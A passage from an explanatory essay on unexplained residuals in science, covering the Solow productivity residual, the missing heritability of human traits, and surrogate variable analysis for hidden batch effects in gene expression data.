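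Several of their corrections have nevertheless become standard practice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the official American release, weights hours of work by the workers' age, education and sex, and combines ninety types of capital using estimated rental prices. The changing mix of workers accounted for about 0.3 percentage points of growth in output per hour in 2024 and 0.4 in 2025. Without the adjustment for workers' characteristics, this growth would have been included in the residual.

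### Electricity, intangible capital and misallocation

Other economists have tried to explain the residual. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2018), in *Explaining growth*, studied seventeen rich countries from 1890 to 2013. From 1913 onwards, the residual made up about half of growth in the United States and 71 per cent in the euro area. They related it to years of schooling, the average age of equipment, and the spread of electricity and of information technology. These four variables explained 52 per cent of the American residual and 58 per cent of the European one, with schooling and electricity contributing most. That leaves about a quarter of American growth and 30 per cent of European growth unexplained.

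These shares are less certain than they look. Electricity output per person in the United States rose more than fiftyfold between 1913 and 2010, but economic growth also increases demand for electricity, so an estimate has to separate that effect from electricity's effect on growth.

Intangible capital consists of lasting assets without a physical form, such as software, research and the way a firm organises its work. Official statistics now count the first two as capital. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2024, software, research and artistic works contributed 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points of capital growth. Capital's weight is a little under 0.4, so these assets added roughly 0.6 points to the growth in combined inputs. If the agency left them out and output stayed the same, the residual for 2024 would be about 2.1 per cent instead of 1.5. The true effect is probably smaller,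 because investment in these assets also counts as output.

Misallocation means that workers or capital are used where they produce less than they could elsewhere. Reed College's *Case of the Day* explains that if farm workers with little to do move to more useful jobs in the cities, output rises without more inputs or new technology. Equitable Growth's *Looking for the roots of total factor productivity growth* describes how the economist Charles Jones divides TFP into knowledge and a factor he calls *M*, which might stand for misallocation or for the measure of our ignorance. One of his examples is the decline of discrimination against women and black workers in higher-level jobs. Chang-Tai Hsieh, Jones and two colleagues estimated in 2019 that better use of talent explained 20 to 40 per cent of the growth in American market output per person from 1960 to 2010. Some of that came through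 more schooling and more women in paid work, which growth accounting already counts as inputs.

These shares cannot simply be added, because the studies cover different periods and start from different residuals. Some factors, such as better schooling, also appear in several of the studies under different headings.

### Errors in the data

Any error in measured output growth causes an equal error in the residual, so if statisticians understate output growth by half a percentage point, the residual is half a point too low. An error of half a point in the growth of capital changes the residual by only about 0.15 points when capital's share is 0.3. Ordinary revisions to source data can change the residual. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025), they raised TFP growth in private business by 0.2 points, to 1.5 per cent.

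Improvements in quality are a larger problem, because statisticians may record the higher price of a better product as inflation. In 1996 a commission estimated that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 0.6 percentage points a year for this reason. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, points out that we cannot assume the error was always that large. If it had affected all prices since 1774, average income in that year would have been $202 in 1992 prices, which he considers implausibly low, instead of $765.

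There is a way to check the data. If all income goes to capital or labour, then *Y* = *RK* + *wL*, where *R* is the rental price of capital and *w* the wage. The growth of output is therefore the weighted growth of the two inputs plus the weighted growth of their prices. Moving the inputs to the other side shows that the residual also equals

*s*ₖ × growth of *R* + *s*ₗ × growth of *w*.

In 1998 Chang-Tai Hsieh used this formula to recalculate the residual for Singapore. The usual method gave a figure near zero, which had surprised many economists because Singapore had grown so fast. Hsieh's calculation, which used wages and rental prices, gave 2.2 per cent a year. The two methods must agree if they use consistent data, so at least one of the statistics was wrong. Singapore's national accounts implied that capital had grown so quickly that its return must have fallen sharply, yet returns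 in financial markets had been fairly steady. Hsieh concluded that the accounts overstated the growth of capital.

### Competition and returns to scale

Even with perfect data, Solow's method still assumes that each input's income share equals its elasticity. The assumption fails when firms have enough market power to charge more than the cost of producing one more unit. Part of the income counted as capital's is then profit from high prices. In the earlier example, suppose prices are 10 per cent above this cost and doubling both inputs would double output. Labour's elasticity is then 0.77 instead of 0.7, and capital's is 0.23 instead of 0.3. The inputs contribute 0.77 + 0.92 = 1.69 points, and the residual rises from 1.1 to 1.31. Hulten accepts that Solow's method cannot correct for this, because it relies on prices to avoid estimating the production function.

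Investment can also benefit firms other than the one that pays for it. Barro describes models in which each firm learns from the investments of all the others, so the economy gains more from capital than the owners of capital earn. If a 1 per cent rise in the country's capital added a further 0.1 per cent to output in this way, capital growth of 4 per cent would add 0.4 percentage points to output growth. The standard calculation would leave those 0.4 points in the residual, even though they came from capital.

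Hulten argues that Solow's derivation doesn't require constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input exactly doubles output, although critics often say the method works only under that assumption. Economists need the assumption only when they have no independent measure of the return to capital and take it to be whatever income remains after wages.

### An accounting identity

The formula Hsieh used also leads to a more radical objection. The formula follows from the accounting identity that all income goes to somebody, so the residual can be calculated even if no production function exists for the whole economy. Felipe and McCombie argue in *The aggregate production function* that when economists fit such functions to national data and find a close match, they have only rediscovered this identity.

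In 1974, Anwar Shaikh invented data on output and capital per worker that spelled the word "HUMBUG" when plotted, and combined them with realistic income shares. Solow's procedure still produced a standard production function that fitted almost perfectly. The invented data serve as a null baseline, showing that a close fit is no evidence of an underlying production function.

Solow answered that his 1957 calculation assumed a production function existed and showed how to interpret the figures on that assumption, and that it had never been a test of the function. He also found that the invented data fitted very badly when he regressed output directly on capital and a steady time trend. Felipe and McCombie find his defence unconvincing because a more flexible trend would restore the close fit.

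Neither side disputes the algebra. The residual measures how fast the average payment to labour and capital is rising, but economists need evidence from outside the calculation to interpret that rise as a shift in what the economy can produce.

### Why "technology" is only a name

Economists often write that technology contributed 1.1 points of growth when they mean that the residual was 1.1 per cent. The explanation is circular if the only evidence for the technology is the growth it is supposed to explain. In *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, Griliches (1988) recalled his discomfort with models that left large residuals, "even when we fudged the issue by renaming them".

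The name is also inaccurate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, TFP reflects efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources as well as technological change. Hulten adds errors in the data and in the model. The residual also leaves out some technological progress. When statisticians count a firm's research spending as capital, they attribute much of the resulting growth to capital.

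The label is hardest to defend when the residual is negative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in June 2026 that TFP had fallen in 70 of 86 American manufacturing industries in 2023. Weak demand is a more natural explanation for many of these declines than a loss of technical knowledge, which is unlikely to have been so widespread in a single year. Output fell in 64 of the industries, and firms do not usually close factories or sell machines as quickly as their sales fall. Barro similarly thinks that negative estimates for Latin America in the 1980s may reflect markets that had become less efficient.

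Treating the residual as explained also spreads its errors to other research. Jorgenson and Griliches complained that many studies of the returns to research spending had credited that spending with all or part of the residual, and so inherited every mistake in the measurement of capital and labour. Griliches had done the same in his early work on agriculture. A convincing explanation would start from a separate measure of the proposed cause and an estimate of its effect that does not use the residual. Schooling comes closest, because economists can count years of education and estimate their value from wages.

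### Recent figures and unmeasured investment

The figures below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, are average annual growth rates, in per cent, for American private business outside farming. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Period | Output | Capital and labour combined | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
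| 2019–25 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in the second quarter of 2026 was 2.2 per cent higher than a year earlier. That figure includes the effect of additional capital, so it is not comparable with TFP. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly TFP series by the economist John Fernald, including a version adjusted for how hard firms work their employees and equipment. Dror Poleg, who tracks five-year averages of the adjusted series, reported that by June 2026 the series had not yet shown a sustained acceleration due to artificial intelligence.

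Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, noted in May 2026 that software investment had grown by 11.1 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024, while TFP growth slowed in 2025. The new software may not yet have made firms much more efficient, and the statistics may also leave out part of what firms are doing. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a new technology requires firms to retrain staff and reorganise their work, and that statisticians mostly don't count this effort as investment.

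In the worked example, suppose firms divert work worth 1 per cent of output into such preparations. Total output still grows by 3 per cent, but measured output grows by about 2 per cent, and the residual drops from 1.1 to 0.1. If the diverted work then stays at the same share of output, and the earlier preparations add a percentage point to annual growth for a few years, the residual rises to 2.1, because statisticians never recorded the capital that produced the extra output. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

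Computers may have followed this pattern. In 1987 Solow wrote that "We can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and Hulten reports that later research linked a late-1990s pickup in productivity to information technology. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues calculated that the level of American TFP in 2017 would be about 16 per cent above the official figure after allowing for unmeasured investment related to computers and software. They inferred the size of that investment from the stock market value of firms that used these technologies, so the correction depends on how well share prices reflect it.

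## Missing heritability in human genetics

In 2008 geneticists could trace about 5 per cent of the variation in people's height to particular places in human DNA, but family studies implied that genes were responsible for 80 per cent or more. *Personal genomes* (Maher, 2008) helped to popularise the name "missing heritability" for the difference. Like the Solow residual, it depends on both what researchers subtract from the total and how well they have measured that total. The search has gone better than many expected, and most of the argument is now about how large the total is.

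### How twins give an estimate of the total

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences. The classic way to estimate it is to compare two kinds of twins. Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, the extra likeness should come from the other half, so doubling it gives

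heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

Correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, give a heritability of 0.8.

The most important assumption, according to *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019), is that identical twins do not also have more similar environments than fraternal twins. Because of the doubling, if more similar treatment raised the identical twins' correlation by 0.05, the estimate would rise by 0.10. *Genes may explain about a third of earnings differences* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that may have overestimated the role of genes for this reason. The study attributed nearly a third of the variation in earnings among 44,500 pairs of American twins to genes, but same-sex twins tend to work at the same companies.

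The missing heritability of a trait is

heritability estimated from relatives − share of variance explained by identified variants.

Both terms are estimates, usually from different people and different methods, and an error in either changes the result. The result is a single number for each trait, so it has no pattern that might point to a cause. Mercury's perihelion posed the same difficulty.

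### The explanations of 2008

A variant is a place where people's DNA differs, most often by a single letter. Geneticists call a one-letter variant a SNP. In a genome-wide association study, or GWAS, they measure hundreds of thousands of SNPs in thousands of people and test each one separately for an association with a trait. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a measured SNP can also reveal the effect of an unmeasured variant nearby.

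Three such studies of height in 2008, the largest with more than 30,000 people, found over forty variants. Maher wrote that if the tallest 5 per cent of a population are 29 centimetres taller than the shortest 5 per cent, genes would account for as many as 27 of those centimetres and the known variants for only 6. (Six is more than 5 per cent of 29 because a spread in centimetres is proportional to the square root of the variance.) Joel Hirschhorn, who led one of the studies, said that asking people how tall their parents were would predict their height far better than the variants did.

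Maher's article listed several possible sources of the missing heritability. Thousands of common variants could have effects too small to detect. Rare variants with larger effects, which the SNPs in these studies mostly missed, could also contribute, as could deleted or duplicated stretches of DNA. Genes could also interact, so that two variants that each add one centimetre alone add five together. This is the failure of additivity that undermines Mill's method of residues. *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* (2013) lists another possibility, that the family studies had overestimated heritability.

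Goldstein (2009), in *Common Genetic Variation and Human Traits*, argued against the first explanation. He ranked twenty known height variants by effect size, fitted a declining curve to them, and extended it until the effects added up to 80 per cent of the variance, which took about 93,000 variants. If so many were involved, he wrote, "in pointing at everything, genetics would point at nothing". He thought rare variants with larger effects were more likely to be responsible, and he saw little reason to keep enlarging the studies of common variants.

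The figure of 93,000 was fragile because it counted nearly all of the variants at the minimum effect on Goldstein's curve, which levels off at 0.0008 per cent of the variance per variant. He estimated that minimum from the twenty strongest effects, and recognised that studies had probably missed some variants with larger effects than this. He calculated that 1,500 variants would be enough if every undiscovered one explained as much as 0.05 per cent.

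### How small effects hide

A simple case shows how much a GWAS can miss. Suppose that 1,000 variants each explain 0.05 per cent of the variance in a trait, so that together they explain half of it. The test for each variant gives a score that varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of about

√(number of people × 0.0005).

The score counts as a discovery only if it is above 5.45 or below −5.45, which would happen by chance five times in 100 million. The threshold is this strict because a GWAS amounts to about a million independent tests, and at the usual 5 per cent level a million tests would yield 50,000 false discoveries.

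| People in the study | Average score | Chance of detecting a given variant | Expected discoveries | Variance they explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 0.07% | 0.7 | 0.03% |
| 34,000 | 4.1 | 9% | 92 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 5.0 | 33% | 326 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 7.1 | 95% | 947 | 47% |

With 10,000 people, the study finds one variant or none, and half of the variance in the trait seems to be missing. With 100,000 people, it finds almost everything. The trait and its variants are the same in both studies, so the size of the residual mostly reflects the size of the study. The second row matches the largest height study Goldstein considered, for which he estimated a similar chance of detection (10 per cent).

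The few early discoveries are also a misleading guide to the remaining variants. In the study of 10,000, a variant can pass the threshold only if it appears to explain at least 0.3 per cent of the variance, six times the true figure. Geneticists call this overestimate the winner's curse. Extrapolating from the first discoveries, as Goldstein did, therefore relies on a sample partly selected by chance.

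### Measuring the sum without finding the parts

The strict threshold is needed to decide which variants affect a trait, but not to estimate how much they all contribute together. *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height* (Yang, Benyamin and colleagues, 2010) estimated this total directly with a method now called GREML, which tests whether people who happen to be more alike genetically are also more alike in height.

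The first step is to calculate a genetic relationship for every pair of people. For persons *j* and *k* it is the average, over all the measured SNPs, of

(*x*ⱼ − 2*p*)(*x*ₖ − 2*p*) / 2*p*(1 − *p*),

where *x* is the number of copies of one version of the SNP that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and *p* is how common that version is. The result is positive for two people who are more alike than average, and sharing a rare version counts for more than sharing a common one.

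Close relatives are genetically similar, but they also tend to share homes and habits. Yang and colleagues therefore removed people until no pair had a relatedness above 0.025, roughly that of cousins two or three times removed. Pairs among the remaining 3,925 people differed only slightly in relatedness, because of chance and very distant ancestry.

The last step relates these small differences to height. If the measured SNPs contribute to the trait, then

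expected (difference in height)² = 2 × total variance − 2 × genetic variance × relationship.

Yang and colleagues plotted the squared difference in height against genetic relatedness for every pair of people and fitted a line. With height scaled to have a variance of about 1, the line had an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01. Half the intercept gives the total variance, 0.99, and half the size of the slope gives the genetic variance, 0.505, which is 51 per cent of the total. GREML itself fits the same relation by maximum likelihood, which is more precise, and gave 45 per cent with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

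For two people with a relationship of 0.02, the expected squared difference is only 1 per cent smaller than for two people with a relationship of zero. The line is still measurable because 3,925 people form 7.7 million pairs. The procedure does not identify any individual variants.

Common SNPs accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in height, while the known variants accounted for 5 per cent. Most of the missing heritability came from variants whose effects were too small to pass the significance threshold. Yang and colleagues attributed the remaining 35 percentage points to variants that the measured SNPs tracked poorly. When they corrected for imperfect tracking and assumed that the causal variants were as common as the measured ones, the estimate rose to 54 per cent. When they assumed rarer causal variants, it rose to 84 per cent, with a standard error of 16 percentage points.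 They added that this showed only that rarer variants could account for the rest.

They also tested the method on simulated traits whose heritability they had set. When the true heritability was 0.8 and the causal variants were as common as the measured SNPs, GREML estimated 0.82 with the causal variants included in the data and 0.68 without them. The correction raised the second estimate to 0.81. When the causal variants were rare and absent from the data, the estimate before correction was only 0.43. Unlike a null baseline, these simulations show how much of a known heritability the method misses.

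GREML is still a fitted model, and its basic form assumes that the effects of all variants follow the same normal distribution. Wang and Lin (2026), in *Heritability estimation using genetic similarity representation*, explain why this is doubtful. Natural selection tends to keep harmful variants with large effects rare, and effects also vary with how closely a variant is correlated with its neighbours. Ignoring these patterns can bias the heritability estimate. A common remedy is to group variants by frequency and correlation and estimate each group's contribution separately, but the result then depends on the grouping. Wang and Lin instead propose weighting the variants, with the weights learned from the data.

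### Height after 2010

The GREML result implied that larger studies would keep finding common variants until they explained about 45 per cent of the variance in height. At the time, the variants found so far suggested a much lower limit. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a study of over 180,000 people that found 180 locations in the genome associated with height. Each explained at most 0.11 per cent of the variance, and together they explained just over 10 per cent. The researchers estimated that finding every other common variant with a similar effect size would raise the total to only about 16 per cent.

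In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues published a GWAS of height in more than 5 million people. The 12,111 variants they identified explained about 40 per cent of the variance in height among people of European ancestry. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as convergence between the variance explained by identified variants and the variance GREML attributes to common SNPs.

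| Evidence | Share of the variance in height |
|---|---|
| About 50 identified variants, by 2010 | 5% |
| 180 identified locations | just over 10% |
| All common SNPs together, by GREML, 2010 | 45% |
| 12,111 identified variants, 2022 | about 40% |
| Earlier estimates from relatives | about 80% |

For common variants, the estimate of how much there was to find came twelve years before most of it was found, and it held up. It also turned out to be a better guide than Goldstein's argument to whether the studies should be enlarged. His worry about usefulness was better founded, because the 12,111 variants lie in segments that cover about a fifth of the genome, which does not narrow the biology down very far.

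### Whole genomes from the UK Biobank

Rare variants remained the main candidate for the rest of the missing heritability. SNP chips measure only selected positions in the genome, so finding rare variants requires sequencing whole genomes. Earlier GREML studies of whole genomes included about 25,000 people and had standard errors as large as 10 percentage points, too large to settle whether rare variants explained the remainder.

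In a paper first published online in November 2025, Wainschtein and colleagues analysed the genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database. They excluded close relatives and studied 40 million variants, including some found in only one of every ten thousand copies of the genome. To allow for the problem with effect sizes, they sorted the variants into eight groups. Across 34 traits and diseases, the variants together explained an average of 28.4 per cent of the variance, ranging from 7.5 per cent for number of children to 70.9 per cent for height.

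To estimate total heritability, they compared 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database, which avoids differences in how separate studies define and measure a trait. Their model of family resemblance included a term for gene interactions and shared environments, except for height and the two cognitive traits, where it instead included a term for people choosing partners like themselves. On average, the genomes accounted for 88 per cent of this pedigree-based heritability. Common variants, those with a frequency of at least 1 per cent, accounted for 68 percentage points and rare variants for the other 20.

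| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from whole genomes | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.882 | 0.709 | 80% |
| Body mass index | 0.392 | 0.339 | 86% |
| Educational attainment | 0.409 | 0.347 | 85% |
| Fluid intelligence score | 0.405 | 0.328 | 81% |
| LDL cholesterol | 0.239 | 0.228 | 95% |
| White blood cell count | 0.319 | 0.324 | 102% |
| Telomere length (the caps on chromosomes) | 0.377 | 0.127 | 34% |
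| Number of children | 0.152 | 0.075 | 49% |

The average of 88 per cent hides a large gap for height, the trait where the puzzle began. That gap is still 0.17, far too large to be chance. The average also includes several shares above 100 per cent, which can only result from error. The paper also counts fifteen traits, measured fairly precisely, for which the two estimates do not differ significantly, and suggests that their heritability is fully accounted for. But for LDL cholesterol, the combined uncertainty is large enough that a gap of 0.06, a quarter of the total, could have gone undetected.

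Wainschtein and colleagues chose the 34 traits from 41 partly because rare variants had a detectable effect on them, so their estimate of the average contribution of rare variants may be too high. Possible sources they list for the missing 12 per cent include still rarer variants, long structural changes, the 8 per cent of the genome absent from their reference map, and pedigree estimates that remain too high. When they added 760 million ultra-rare variants, the estimate for number of children rose from 0.074 to 0.126, close to the figure from relatives. The same analysis gave significantly negative heritabilities for many other traits. Heritability is a share of variance and can't be negative, so they took this as a sign that the model does not suit such rare variants.

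They then ran a GWAS on 452,618 people to find which variants were responsible. It found 12,129 associations, 886 of them with rare variants. On average, these associations explained 31 per cent of the common-variant heritability and 11 per cent of the rare-variant heritability, or a little under a quarter of the pedigree-based total. The measured variants account for about 88 per cent of the heritability of these traits, but most of the variants that carry it remain unidentified.

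Goldstein was partly right about rare variants. One deletion in the gene *ASGR1*, with a frequency of 0.8 per cent, raises the level of a liver and bone enzyme by 1.43 standard deviations. It explains about 3 per cent of the variance in that level, more than any other variant in the study explains for its trait. But the average rare association explained 0.027 per cent of the variance in its trait, only slightly more than the 0.023 per cent for common ones. Rare associations also tended to lie close to common ones for the same trait, so they have mostly not led to a new and shorter list of genes.

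### Which total to explain

Within weeks of the paper's publication, people on both sides of the long argument over genes and environment were citing it as a victory, as Scott Alexander describes in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*. One side pointed out that genomes now accounted for almost all of the heritability, so the missing genes did exist. The other pointed out that the heritability was low. On average, the new pedigree estimates were only about 60 per cent of typical estimates from twins.

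Both descriptions fit the same figures. The 34 pedigree estimates average 0.33, which implies twin estimates of about 0.56. Whole genomes account for 0.28, which is most of the pedigree estimate but only half of the twin estimate. The dispute is therefore over whether the twin estimates were right.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that they were not. His evidence comes from comparing methods that are open to different errors. Two of them use the randomness of inheritance within families. Siblings share half of their varying DNA on average, but the exact share differs by chance by a few percentage points from pair to pair. Sibling regression tests whether pairs who share more are also more alike. Relatedness disequilibrium regression, or RDR, compares people from different families after adjusting for how similar their parents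 are, which leaves only the random part of inheritance. Both methods separate the effects of genes from those of the environment that parents provide and of conditions that differ between regions and ancestries.

| Method | What could inflate it | Are interactions included? | Average heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | More similar environments for identical twins | Yes | 50–60% |
| Relatives of all degrees | Environments that closer relatives share | Partly | 33–42% |
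| Sibling regression | Siblings influencing each other | Partly | about 30% |
| RDR | Little | Hardly | about 30% |
| Whole genomes of unrelated people | Environments that vary with ancestry or region | Hardly | 28% |

The last three methods used data from separate groups of people in Iceland, 23andMe's customer base and the UK Biobank, and their results agree closely. Gusev concludes that twin studies overstate heritability about twofold. The agreement is good evidence because methods with such different weaknesses are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. It would be stronger evidence if all the methods had covered the same traits, but the three studies mostly examined different ones, and Gusev took the twin figures from still other studies.

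Alexander thinks the question is still open, partly because nobody has convincingly explained what raised the twin estimates. Heritability estimates for blood cell counts and similar traits fall as far below the twin estimates as those for education do, yet it is hard to see how parents or schools could affect white blood cell counts by treating identical twins more alike. Measurement error also lowers the estimate for intelligence. The UK Biobank used a short intelligence test with a reliability of 0.61, and random errors in a test count as variation that genes do not explain. Critics who correct for this raise the study's heritability estimate for intelligence to 55 per cent.

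The within-family results are also noisy, because siblings who share a few percentage points more of their DNA are only slightly more alike. For educational attainment, Gusev cites a study of about 80,000 sibling pairs that estimated heritability at 7.6 per cent, with a standard error of 9.5, and another that estimated it at −10 per cent, with a standard error of 11. The first result is compatible with anything from zero to about 26 per cent, all below the 34.7 per cent that Wainschtein and colleagues obtained from unrelated people.

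The largest study of this kind, published in October 2026, used 500,000 sibling pairs (discussed in Turkheimer 2026, *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*). It found significant heritability for ten of its fourteen traits, but not for birth weight, number of children, physical activity or handedness. Turkheimer, a psychologist who has spent decades on twin research, now puts the heritability of behaviour at about half the old twin estimates, and he says researchers still do not completely understand why it is lower.

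### Ancestry, regions and partners

Unrelated people can also share an environment if their ancestors came from the same area. According to Gusev, the UK Biobank genomes gave heritabilities of 48 to 61 per cent for educational attainment and intelligence before any adjustment for ancestry or place. Adjusting for ancestry reduced these estimates to between 40 and 43 per cent, and adjusting for place of birth in increasing detail reduced them to between 32 and 34 per cent. The same adjustments hardly changed the estimate for height. The unadjusted GREML estimates for educational attainment and intelligence included some of the effect of where in Britain people grew up, much as a regression slope absorbs the effect of a missing variable. Wainschtein and colleagues stopped at 100 birthplace groups, and nobody knows whether that is too few or too many.

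Assortative mating, the tendency to choose partners like oneself, causes a different error. Tall people tend to have children with tall people, so variants that increase height occur together more often than by chance. Wainschtein and colleagues noticed the effect because two methods disagreed. For height, the simpler method, based on a regression like the one in Yang and colleagues' plot, gave an estimate of 0.86, while GREML gave 0.71. After they allowed for assortative mating, the simpler method gave 0.70. Educational attainment showed the same pattern. For the other traits, the two methods agreed closely.

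Assortative mating should lower twin estimates of heritability, although some participants in the debate have suggested that it explains why those estimates are high. When parents are genetically alike, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants. This raises their correlation and brings it closer to that of identical twins, so the formula gives a lower heritability.

### Phantom heritability

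In 2012 Or Zuk and colleagues argued that some of the missing heritability could be "phantom heritability", an illusion created by interactions between genes. They noted that the twin formula, which doubles the difference between two correlations, is exact only if genetic effects are additive.

Suppose that the added effects of single variants account for 30 per cent of the variance in a trait, interactions between pairs of variants for 20 per cent, and chance events for the rest. Identical twins share everything genetic, so their correlation is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Fraternal twins share half of the single variants but only a quarter of the pairs, because they have to share both members. Their correlation is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. The formula then gives

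2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6.

That is twice the additive share and more than the whole genetic contribution of 0.5. A GWAS that found every variant and measured each effect perfectly would explain 30 per cent of the variance, leaving a gap of 30 percentage points that no further variant could fill.

Heritability in the narrow sense, which is the one that matters here, counts only additive effects, and Yang and colleagues had dismissed interactions in 2010 for that reason. Zuk argued that the usual estimate of narrow-sense heritability nevertheless includes interactions. *Missing heritability*, a blog post on the paper, quotes the campaign group GeneWatch as concluding that much of the heritability of common diseases "may not exist". In *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, Gusev adds that twin models count as heritability any interaction between genes and the environment that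 twins share.

Within-family methods can test whether interactions between variants matter. Siblings share many more combinations of variants than people from different families do, so interactions should make sibling regression give higher heritability estimates than RDR. On average the two methods agree, and a purely additive model generally fitted Wainschtein and colleagues' data on relatives well. Both results suggest that interactions are minor for most traits.

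Body mass index may be an exception. Gusev finds heritability estimates of 29 to 34 per cent from RDR and whole genomes, 39 to 55 per cent from sibling regression, and 65 to 75 per cent from twins. Interactions would produce this order, and a genetic tendency to gain weight could plausibly matter more in some households than in others. However, the estimates come from different countries and studies, so the differences could have other causes.

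### Variance and causes

Turkheimer argues that even if the two totals eventually agree for every trait, this would not explain why people differ. In *Missing Heritability Revisited* he repeats a point made famous by the biologist Richard Lewontin, that dividing up variance is not the same as dividing up causes. Heritability describes a population at a particular time. If genetic and environmental differences each contribute half of the variance in a trait, its heritability is 50 per cent. If the environmental variance then falls by half, because schools or diets become more equal, heritability rises to 67 per cent even though nobody's genes have changed. On this view, a trait has no true heritability for better methods to converge on.

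The estimates are still useful despite this objection. They limit how well anyone could predict a trait from DNA in a given population, and geneticists learned from them in 2010 that there were common variants to be found. But how much genetic influence there is, which variants are responsible, and how they work are separate questions, and an answer to one can come decades before an answer to the next. Turkheimer made a bet with the political scientist Charles Murray, who expected scientists to have largely worked out the causes of differences in IQ by 2025. Turkheimer sees little progress towards that, and doubts that complex human behaviour will ever have a mechanistic explanation of this kind.

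Prospects are better for traits closer to the body's chemistry. The *ASGR1* deletion gives biologists one gene with a large effect to investigate in the laboratory. Geneticists have already identified rare variants that account for about a third of the rare-variant heritability of cholesterol, and Wainschtein and colleagues confirmed this in a separate group of about 67,000 people. For intelligence and number of children, the identified variants explain almost none of the heritability that the same study attributes to the genome.

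## Hidden variables in gene expression data

A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that cells make from it. A typical study measures the expression of thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples and looks for genes whose expression differs between groups, such as patients and healthy people. Expression also depends on the day a laboratory processed the sample, the mixture of cells in it and the donor's ancestry. Each of these variables can change the expression of hundreds of genes, and often nobody has recorded it. When a model omits a variable that affects many genes, their residuals are related, so researchers can sometimes reconstruct the variable from the residuals alone.

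Assigning samples to processing days at random does not remove the problem, because all the genes share the same assignment. If the patients' samples happen to fall mostly on one day, every gene sensitive to the day will seem to respond to the disease. If the patients' samples are spread evenly across days, the day only adds scatter, which hides real differences.

### Two unrecorded batches

Suppose a laboratory measures four genes in four healthy people (samples 1–4) and four patients (samples 5–8). It processes samples 1, 2, 3 and 5 in one batch and the others in a second batch, but doesn't record which samples were in which batch. The measurements contain no noise.

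| Gene | Healthy | Patients | Observed difference | True effect of the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 14, 14, 14, 14 | +4 | +4 |
| B | 10, 10, 10, 14 | 10, 14, 14, 14 | +2 | 0 |
| C | 20, 20, 20, 12 | 20, 12, 12, 12 | −4 | 0 |
| D | 10, 10, 10, 6 | 12, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | +2 |

Comparing the two groups' averages gives the right answer for gene A, false effects for B and C, and no effect for D, where there is one. Subtracting each group's average leaves these residuals:

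| Gene | Healthy | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | −1, −1, −1, +3 | −3, +1, +1, +1 |
| C | +2, +2, +2, −6 | +6, −2, −2, −2 |
| D | +1, +1, +1, −3 | +3, −1, −1, −1 |

The rows for B, C and D are multiples of one pattern, which suggests a single hidden variable. The pattern correlates only imperfectly with the batch, at 0.87, because the group averages have absorbed the part of the batch effect that is correlated with the disease. Adding the pattern to the regression would not change any of the observed differences, because it comes from the residuals, which are always uncorrelated with the variables already in the model.

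### Surrogate variable analysis

Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, deal with this by using the residuals to find the affected genes and then going back to those genes' original values. The procedure, often shortened to SVA, runs as follows:

1. Fit the known variables to every gene and put the residuals in a matrix, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample.
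2. Find the pattern across samples that accounts for the largest share of the squared residuals, then the next largest, and so on. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives all the patterns at once, with a strength *d* for each. The share of pattern *k* is *d*ₖ² / (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …).
3. Shuffle each gene's residuals separately, fit the known variables again and recalculate the shares. Shuffling keeps the size of each gene's residuals but breaks any alignment between genes. Repeat this many times, and keep a pattern only if few of the shuffled matrices give it as large a share.
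4. For each pattern kept, select the genes whose expression is associated with it.
5. Find the shared patterns in those genes' original expression values, and take the one most correlated with the residual pattern. This is the surrogate variable.
6. Add the surrogate variables to the regression for every gene, with a separate coefficient for each gene.

In the toy case, one pattern accounts for all of the residuals, which almost never happens after shuffling. The fourth step selects genes B, C and D, and the fifth gives a surrogate variable whose correlation with the batch is 0.998. With that variable in the regression, the estimated effects of the disease are +4.0, +0.3, −0.5 and +1.7, close to the true values. The remaining error comes from gene D, which responds to the disease as well as the batch. Genes B and C alone would recover the batch exactly. Later versions of the software can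 weight the genes instead of selecting a subset, so that genes like D count for less.

### Simulations, kidneys and yeast

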